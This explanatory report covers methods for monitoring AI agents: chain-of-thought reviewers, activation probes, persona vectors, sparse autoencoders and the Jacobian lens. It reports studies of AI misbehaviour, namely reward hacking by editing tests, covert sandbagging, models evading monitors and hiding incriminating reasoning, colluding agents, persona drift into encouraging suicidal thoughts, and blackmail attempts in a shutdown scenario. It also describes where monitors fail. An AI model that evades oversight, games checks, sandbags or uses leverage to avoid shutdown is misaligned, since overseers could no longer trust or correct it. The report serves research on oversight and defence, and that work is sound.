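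### Why the reasoning may be incomplete

A model can work things out in its activations without including them in its written reasoning. In August 2025, the think tank AEI warned against treating a chain of thought as a perfect transcript of a model's thinking. According to Gizmodo, an earlier paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

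In March 2026 the evidence still looked encouraging. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, Korbak, Carroll and Baker reported on tests of whether models can reason in a particular way when told to, for instance without mentioning certain things. Models were bad at this, which suggested that they would also be bad at hiding a plan. The researchers proposed the test as an early warning, and OpenAI began publishing the results for its new models.

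In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to misbehave and avoid detection, it could sometimes do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that, in one test, merely telling the model that a monitor read its reasoning led it to write less.

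The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested some of the abilities a model could use to evade monitors. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

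Reviewers that could also read the model's actions did much better than those limited to its reasoning, and on one set of sabotage tasks a specialised reviewer with the whole trajectory caught nearly everything. This is a strong argument for never relying on reasoning alone. But access to actions doesn't fully make up for the loss of monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* points out that the system card also reports lower monitorability for reviewers with the full context. Sandbagging is especially hard to catch because a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake, and OpenAI says it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably.

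OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside unrelated text. When researchers gave it a secret maths problem that it could not solve without writing out its reasoning, a reviewer with the full context always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs little or no written reasoning. This may be too optimistic, because reasoning can help with a harmful plan without revealing it. For example, the shop's agent could write out 84 ÷ 2 = 42 but leave out why it wanted two refunds.

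Lower monitorability also makes a low number of flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, but the reviewer may have raised fewer flags partly because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse models' increasing control over their reasoning, and how to defend against misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. It is also exploring monitors that read activations, and training methods that would make reasoning easier to monitor without teaching models to hide things. It admits that these efforts may not be enough.

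People disagree about the cause of the decline. Astra makes some use of looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything. This allows more unwritten computation. OpenAI's researchers think the design had little effect and attribute the decline mainly to a more capable model. If they are right, other developers can expect the same problem as their models improve. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

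### Keeping the reviewer's verdicts out of training

The 2025 study shows why training the monitored model on a good reviewer's verdicts can backfire. If an alarm lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it is doing. Training reinforces both, and the developer can no longer tell from the reasoning which one happened.

The developer can still act on the alarms in other ways. Baker and colleagues fixed the flaws in their training tasks that had made cheating possible, and the rate of cheating fell. Developers may also want to train a model's reasoning to be polite enough to show to customers. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise the reasoning for customers instead, so that the original reasoning isn't trained to be presentable.

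Training puts some pressure on the reasoning anyway. A length limit rewards a model for writing less, and a model trained only on its final answers may still learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to poorly rewarded answers.

Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had already been affected by a separate, much smaller one. Redwood Research considers the repetition more worrying than the immediate damage, since Anthropic did not rely heavily on written reasoning in its risk assessments. It also believes that Anthropic's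 models revealed less in their reasoning than OpenAI's did at the time, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason.

OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It compared the affected models with others and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood staff who reviewed a draft mostly agreed, but pointed out that the tests could miss the loss of rare warning signs. If training taught a model to stop mentioning a dangerous aim that it would previously have mentioned in one run out of 1,000, its average score would hardly change.

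Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward calculation received. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the samples would almost certainly have included at least one faulty episode (1 − 0.92^100 is more than 99.9%). The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. An automated test can cover far more episodes. It changes the reasoning in a recorded run, keeps everything else the same and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the training process is grading the reasoning.

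## Reading a model's internal activations with probes

A reviewer model can judge only what an agent writes and does. If the shop's agent splits a refund in two without explaining why, the reviewer has to guess the reason. A probe instead reads the agent's activations, which the agent's model computes for every token (a fragment of text), whether or not it writes out its reasoning. The probe may therefore detect a plan that the agent never mentions.

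### How to build a probe

The shop could build a probe to detect when its agent gets round the refund limit, as long as it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. There are five steps:

1. Collect runs in which the agent got round the limit, along with similar runs in which it kept to it, and label them.
2. Feed each run through the model and save every token's activations at one layer, often one near the middle.
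3. Fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score w·h + b tends to be high for tokens in the off-track runs and low for the rest. Here h is the token's list of activations.
4. Combine the token scores into one score for the whole run.
5. Test the probe on runs from another source.

The expression w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If h is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w is (1.0, 0.5, 1.5) and b is −1.0, the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 1.9. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this into a probability of 0.87. In logistic regression, the usual way to fit a simple probe, a program adjusts w and b, without changing the model itself, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

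A cruder method often works too. The analyst averages the activations from the off-track runs, subtracts the average of those from the normal runs, and uses the difference as w. Researchers call w a direction in activation space, and a high score means that a token's activations lie far along it.

Real failures can be too rare to train on, so researchers often have another model write examples. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, had few real examples of agents concealing facts or answering evasively. It used Gemini 3.8 Flash to write matching deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 scenario templates. It then ran these and the real cases through GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded activations at layer 27, and trained a probe for each kind of deception. A run's score was the highest score the probe gave any of its tokens. A model may process a lie it reads differently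 from a lie it is composing, so a probe trained on another model's dialogues needs to be tested on the monitored model's own runs.

### Why running a probe is cheap

An operator who runs the model already has the activations, so a probe adds very little computation. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token. Its activation lists have 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe adds about 16,000 operations. A reviewer model, by contrast, has to process the whole conversation again. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a reviewer as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running the system.

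A probe also produces its score while the model is still writing, early enough to stop the model's next action. Most of the work comes beforehand, in labelling examples and training the probe. Some of that work has to be repeated for each new version of the model, because the old probe's weights may not fit the new activations.

### Turning thousands of token scores into one

The shop wants one verdict for each run, and a long run can have thousands of scored tokens. Suppose 20 of 10,000 tokens score 5 and the rest score −1. The mean is (20 × 5 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.988. A harmless run in which every token scores −1 has a mean of −1, so the mean barely reflects the 20 suspicious tokens.

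The maximum is 5, which reveals them at once. But a maximum also gives harmless text many chances to produce one stray high score. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the probability of at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of independent chances and p is the probability of a false alarm on each. Ten chances at 5% each make about 40%. With 10,000 windows of text and only a 0.01% chance for each, a harmless run sets off the alarm about 63% of the time. Neighbouring windows share words, so they are not independent. This usually lowers the figure, but longer texts still cause more false alarms.

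A common compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the 20 suspicious tokens give a score of 5 if they are consecutive. A single stray token scoring 5 among nine ordinary tokens gives (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4. The method fails if the suspicious tokens are scattered across the text.

Attention probes average the scores of a text's tokens and learn how much weight to give each one. Suppose suspicious tokens score 5, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe gives suspicious tokens 20 times as much weight. A text of 100 tokens with 20 suspicious ones then scores (400 × 5 − 80)/480 = 4.0. With the same 20 in a text of 10,000 tokens, the score drops to (400 × 5 − 9,980)/10,380, or about −0.77. A probe that works well on short texts can therefore miss the same content in a long one.

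### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested most of the probes on very long ones. The long normal inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. To make long attack inputs, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or between large collections of harmless code.

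| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms on long normal inputs | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The 82.1% comes from the worst of several designs that use maximums, while another had a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. The researchers chose the windowed attention probe in the last row for further work. An attention probe trained on long inputs did about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks with 1.2% false alarms. However, it cost 22 times as much to train.

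The chosen probe was weaker on attacks that developed over several turns, missing 26%, and on those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42%. A reviewer based on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, but raised about twice as many false alarms as the probe on harmless cybersecurity questions. On a combined measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, the probe's error was 2.6% and the reviewer's was 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

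Sending only the unclear cases, about 8% of the total, to the reviewer gave a lower error than either monitor alone, but the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probes Google now uses on Gemini check only what users send. A probe meant to detect an agent going off track also has to check what the agent itself does.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Live text also differs from training examples in ways other than length. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe trained on artificial conversations would work on very different ones. The probe is designed to flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

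GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts often used words that gave away the answer, so the researchers had it invent situations and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous examples and those in which words like "minor" or "trivial" gave away the answer. They then trained several kinds of probe on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The tests used six outside datasets, including medical records, conversations involving tools and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of reviewer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and probing took roughly a millionth of the compute.

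At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best reviewer model. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, far more than most services would see. If only one in 100 were high-stakes, the probe would, at the same rates, flag 43 conversations correctly and 99 wrongly in every 10,000.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only leads to a second check. In one test, a reviewer model with 8 billion parameters examined only the 40% of cases on which the probe was least certain, and the two together did as well as the reviewer did when it checked every case. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its results, and with more examples it outperformed the best reviewer that relied on a prompt alone.

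Some of the probe's mistakes show that it was responding partly to wording and tone. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes or respectable language, as in a call for "responsible money laundering", could lower the score of a serious request. GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly reproduce GPT-4o's criteria for what matters, though human checkers agreed with most of the labels.

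An agent can stay on track even when the stakes are high. The shop's agent, for example, might answer a question about an allergic reaction perfectly well. The operator can use a probe like this to choose which conversations to check more closely, but needs another monitor to determine whether anything went wrong.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe for cheating by the agent itself. Goodfire sells software for examining models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers subtracted average activations on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking.

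To see what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers that design computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal work. Another described an AI system that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept rather than an accident of the code examples.

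But these passages also show that text about cheating can activate the direction when nobody is cheating. An agent that finds a weakness in a test and honestly reports it could therefore trigger the probe. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that earlier deception probes also fired on honest text that discussed deception.

Goodfire reports that three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, engaged in reward hacking in 50% to 96% of their runs on three agent benchmarks. Goodfire counts a broad range of behaviour as reward hacking, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the figures don't mean that most runs involved something as blatant as disabling a test.

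The company says its probes catch cheating that reviewers of written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. This would be valuable now that models such as GPT-6 Astra leave less evidence of cheating in their written reasoning. However, any monitor can catch more cheating by flagging more runs, so a buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on the same runs and for an independent test.

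Goodfire suggests using the flags to pause runs and to find training tasks that reward cheating, so that developers can fix those tasks. This would keep the probe's score out of the model's reward. If the score were part of the reward, the model could learn to cheat without activating the probe.

Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text it processes, so they contain no information beyond the complete text and the model's weights. In theory, a perfect reader with both could do as well as any probe, but real reviewers are far from perfect and may see only part of the text. Probes have an advantage because the model has already done the hard work of interpreting the conversation, and they can reuse that work with little extra compute.

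### Linear and flexible probes

A linear probe adds up the evidence from separate activations, so it fails when the meaning of one activation depends on another. For example, two activations might each be 1 or −1, with a run off track only when the two match. Whatever the weights, the scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to the probe's bias term, and so do the scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So no threshold can put both off-track cases above both normal ones. Multiplying the two activations solves the problem, because the product is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't.

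In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add products like these in stages. The probe starts with an ordinary linear score. If the probability is clearly high or low, say above 90% or below 10%, it stops. Otherwise it adds terms for pairs of activations, then for groups of three, and so on up to five. Training follows the same order and holds the earlier terms constant while fitting the next, so the probe gives a usable answer at whatever stage it stops.

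The researchers tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many deliberate attempts to fool a monitor. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Five-stage probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
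| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The gain over a linear probe ranges from almost nothing to 1.35 points. Oldfield and colleagues found that accuracy improved by up to 10% on some models for particular kinds of harmful prompt. Stopping early on easy cases often gave nearly the full benefit with little more computation than the linear probe.

Changing the data mattered much more. All the probes scored between 95 and 99 on examples held back from the training set, then lost 9 to 13 points on the separate test set. An operator with limited time would probably gain more from better examples than from a more flexible formula. The five-stage probe also averages activations over the whole prompt before scoring them, so on very long inputs it could have the same trouble as the plain average in Google DeepMind's tests.

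### Following a model's character through a conversation

Operators can also use a direction in activation space to track gradual changes. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, track character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain description of the trait. The direction is the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't. An operator can then measure how far each new reply lies along that direction. For the shop, a steady rise in sycophancy might be an early sign that the agent will grant refunds it shouldn't.

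*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that tracks a model's whole default character, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, with five prompts for every role. Another model checked whether the answers were in character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across the fully acted roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The difference is the assistant axis, and a low value on it means the model has moved away from its usual character.

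They then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI system playing the user. For each of four subjects, they ran 100 conversations with each pairing of model and simulated user. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. It can happen within a single conversation, unlike the drift the shop measures over weeks of traffic.

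In one case, Llama talked with a simulated user in distress. It was cautious at first, but its position on the axis fell during the conversation, and it ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation and kept the activations from falling below a set level on the axis, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

To check whether a low value predicts harm more generally, the researchers gave the models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which means that position on the axis explains at most about a quarter of the variation. Playing an angel takes a model about as far from its usual character as playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers.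 An alarm based on this axis alone would therefore flag a lot of harmless role play.

The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. Much of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be a response to the current subject. Monitoring the axis would still be useful, since an operator may want to watch conversations with distressed users closely, but a classifier that reads only the user's messages might find many of the same conversations.

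Lu and colleagues see real-time monitoring in deployed systems as a possible next step. Their results may not carry over to current products, because they used simulated users and three models that were not at the frontier and did not write out their reasoning.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may be a topic, a style or an instruction rather than the behaviour the operator cares about. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with groups of AI agents that discussed a decision and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards a particular option. Published probes had seemed almost perfect at telling such colluders from honest agents, but in those tests all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude.

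Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse. A probe built to the published recipe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A new probe trained on refusers reached 1.00, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text. It had mostly been responding to the instructions, including the note about refusing, though some of the fall may have occurred because the shortened text was unlike anything in the probe's training data.

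The activations did seem to contain information about the decision itself. When agents with identical instructions could choose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. It was still a weak alarm, catching only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes did much better on agents that had acquired the goal through training and had no instruction, reaching an AUROC of 0.995, although they may have detected some other trace of that training.

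The shop can apply the same check. If its off-track examples all contain a customer who demands a way round the refund limit, the probe may learn to recognise demanding customers. The normal examples should therefore include runs in which a customer makes the same demand and the agent refuses. The shop should also score each run before the second payment goes through. Otherwise the probe may just detect a completed double refund, which a rule could find without a probe.

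A probe can also rank cases well but fail as an alarm. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had read hidden malicious instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. Models may also respond to being watched. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Das and colleagues, who warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe then caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold, though its AUROC hardly changed.

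Even a sound probe detects only the property it was built for. A probe for evasion of refund limits will probably miss an agent that invents a delivery date, so the operator has to decide in advance which failures to look for. A shop that rents a closed model cannot record the model's activations. It could replay its transcripts through an open model, as *AgentDecept* did with its dialogues, but the probe would then measure how the open model processes the conversation, not what the closed model computed while writing its replies.

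## How monitoring differs from interpretability research

Monitoring teams use probes to decide whether a run needs attention, while interpretability researchers use them to study how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. A probe can work very well for monitoring even if it explains almost nothing about that computation.

| | Monitoring | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
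| Question | Is this run going wrong? | How does the model compute this? |
| Test of success | Few misses and false alarms on live traffic | An explanation that holds up when researchers change the activations |
| Time allowed | Seconds to hours, depending on how soon harm could follow | Often weeks or months |
| Who uses the result | Staff who can stop or review the run | Researchers, and developers who want to fix the cause |

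An operator can choose a monitor for cheating by its measured performance, without any theory of why agents cheat. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might instead edit the tests so that they always pass, and the operator wants to catch this before anyone relies on the code. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting this kind of cheating, compared six language models as detectors. The best three reached an AUROC of 0.96. At the same threshold, Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest examples, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

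An interpretability researcher would ask what the agent represents internally when it decides to edit the tests, which part of its training produced this, and whether changing the representation would stop the cheating. The answers would come too late for that run, but they might help the developer prevent cheating in later ones.

### Why good prediction is not an explanation

Cheating code usually passes its tests, so a probe can score well just by detecting whether the code passes. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating detectors for generated code, found that some of its simpler probes had partly learned to do this. Their AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.977 when the evaluation labels also counted failed attempts to cheat. Two more-flexible probes still scored 0.995 and 0.996.

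An AUROC of 0.977 is still very good, and an operator might be happy to use such a probe. But the score doesn't show that the probe has found the model's intention to cheat. Even a probe that tracks cheating itself may detect information in the activations that has no effect on what the model does next.

To test whether a signal has an effect, researchers can change it while the model runs. One method, ablation, removes a direction from the activations. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the later layers compute the model's output from h − (h·v)v instead of h. For example, if h is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2.6 and the new list is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v.

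If removing the direction makes the coding agent cheat less but still write working code, and removing random directions of similar size makes no difference, the direction probably plays a causal part in the cheating. If removing it changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example of a probe failing this test. It studied cases where the language model Minerva-7B gave a false answer although its activations contained signs of the true one. Removing the direction that a linear probe used restored the true answer for none of 25 prompts, while removing the direction for the false word restored it for 11. The study covered only one model and a small set of prompts, but it shows that the direction that best separates two groups of examples may not be the one that drives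 the model's answer.

An operator can still use a signal that plays no causal part in a failure, as long as the two keep occurring together. A new model version or a new kind of task may end that correlation. For instance, a probe meant to catch cheating that had learned to detect passing code would become less useful if many attempts at cheating started to fail.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

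A model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate the concepts. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned in training. It is trained to reproduce the original list accurately while using as few directions as possible. Researchers call these directions features and name them by looking at the text that activates them. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more.

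Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would also lead to better monitors. A probe built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so work better on unfamiliar text.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on many classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. On average, probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every setting they tried. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that it had wanted SAEs to succeed, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once it compared them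 with a strong enough method.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which they disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards). They also put harmful text in innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. For the final test, they used other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training data.

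An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed. Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority as a result.

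The SAE did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected this before the comparison. The linear probe benefited from the correction, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, though the researchers think they could have found the problem by other means.

Those who still see value in SAEs mostly defend them for other purposes. Smith and colleagues recommend them for exploring unexplained failures, where nobody yet knows what to label, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out benefits on other tasks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field more broadly, noting that a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions contributed to a record-setting classifier in 2013, and that discoveries about how language models copy patterns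 led to better model designs. These benefits came from using research to improve models rather than from better monitoring.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method that reads a model's activations as a list of words. It estimates what the activations dispose the model to say, now or later, even if the model never says it.

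A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how a small change to each activation at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, both at that point in the text and at later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix, J, for each layer. The averaging cancels out effects that are peculiar to one context. To read a list of activations h, the lens applies J and then the model's own final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary:

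lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

W holds a list of numbers for each token, norm rescales the values, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy example without the rescaling, J·h is (1, 2), and the lists are (0.5, 2.0) for "fake" and (1.0, 0.5) for "code". "Fake" scores 4.5 and "code" scores 2.0, so "fake" ranks higher.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the representations behind these words changes the model's answers. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one and left the rest of the activations alone, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they split the representations of many concepts into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put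 the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

The researchers also tested a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens's output included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words about tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most of the altered runs.

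An interpretability researcher can also use the lens to study the cheating coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, first on invented documents describing coding cheats and then on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. The model finally received safety training. Gurnee's team compared versions from each stage with an ordinary model on 40 routine coding requests, such as one for a program to validate credit-card numbers. When they forced the answer to that request to begin with "I", the lens's top words for the versions trained on cheating included "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while those for the ordinary model included "code" and "request".

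These words appeared as soon as the model learned from the documents. The coding practice strengthened them, and the safety training weakened them without removing them. A developer could use this pattern to work out which stage of training to change, which an alarm on a single run would not reveal. The finding is weaker evidence of a mechanism than the blackmail experiment, because the researchers only read the activations and did not remove the words to see whether the cheating stopped. The documents were also about cheating, so the words may partly reflect that subject.

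### What it would take to run the lens as a monitor

The lens needs little computation, since it takes one matrix multiplication per layer and the matrices have to be computed only once for each model. The larger obstacle is turning its list of words into an alarm. Someone has to choose which words count, combine them into a score, and measure the errors on normal traffic, where "fictional" may appear because a user is discussing a novel.

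*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) did this for prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. The detector counted words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" in the lens, along with a wider set of related concepts. It fed these counts and other features into a logistic regression, fitted on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts and checked on another 170. Each model needed its own fit. Used this way, the lens is an input to a probe, and the probe needs labelled examples, as probes usually do. Some features came from the model's first 20 output tokens, so the detector could not always raise an alarm before the reply began.

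Gurnee and colleagues tried a simpler score for whether a model recognises an evaluation, based on just the terms "fictional" and "simulation". On transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, the score had an AUROC of 0.853 against another interpretability tool, but this measures agreement between two tools, either of which could be wrong. Of 16 sets of evaluations, only ten scored higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. An alarm based on this score would miss many tests or flag many normal conversations.

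Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, looked for a more independent test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. As intended, the symbol became much more common when the prompt said that the model was being evaluated, rising from 2.6% to 93.9% of answers on one set of harmful requests.

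The researchers then used the activations from before the symbol appeared to predict whether it would. They tried ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None predicted the symbol reliably. The researchers built these tools on the original Qwen and applied them to the retrained version, so the tools might do better on other models. Still, an operator would want much stronger results before relying on the lens to detect a model's hidden awareness of a test.

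The lens may miss some failures entirely. It can show only concepts that fit in one token, though the researchers have started to extend it to longer phrases. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the representations it reads, so a model that had cheated often enough might cheat again without "fake" or "trick" appearing. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for review but don't claim that it is sufficient as a monitor.

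### How much a monitor gains from explanation

Amodei sees interpretability as the way to make monitoring trustworthy. He wants an MRI-like scan for AI that would find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive. He argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he was willing to bet that a true scan would exist within five to ten years. He also hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage, so he isn't a neutral judge of its prospects.

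In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should choose methods by how useful they are on a concrete task. They recommend starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this way of choosing projects favours whatever beats a simple method today, even if it explains nothing. That is a serious risk for basic research, which may take years to produce useful results, but an operator choosing a monitor has good reason to care about the errors it makes now.

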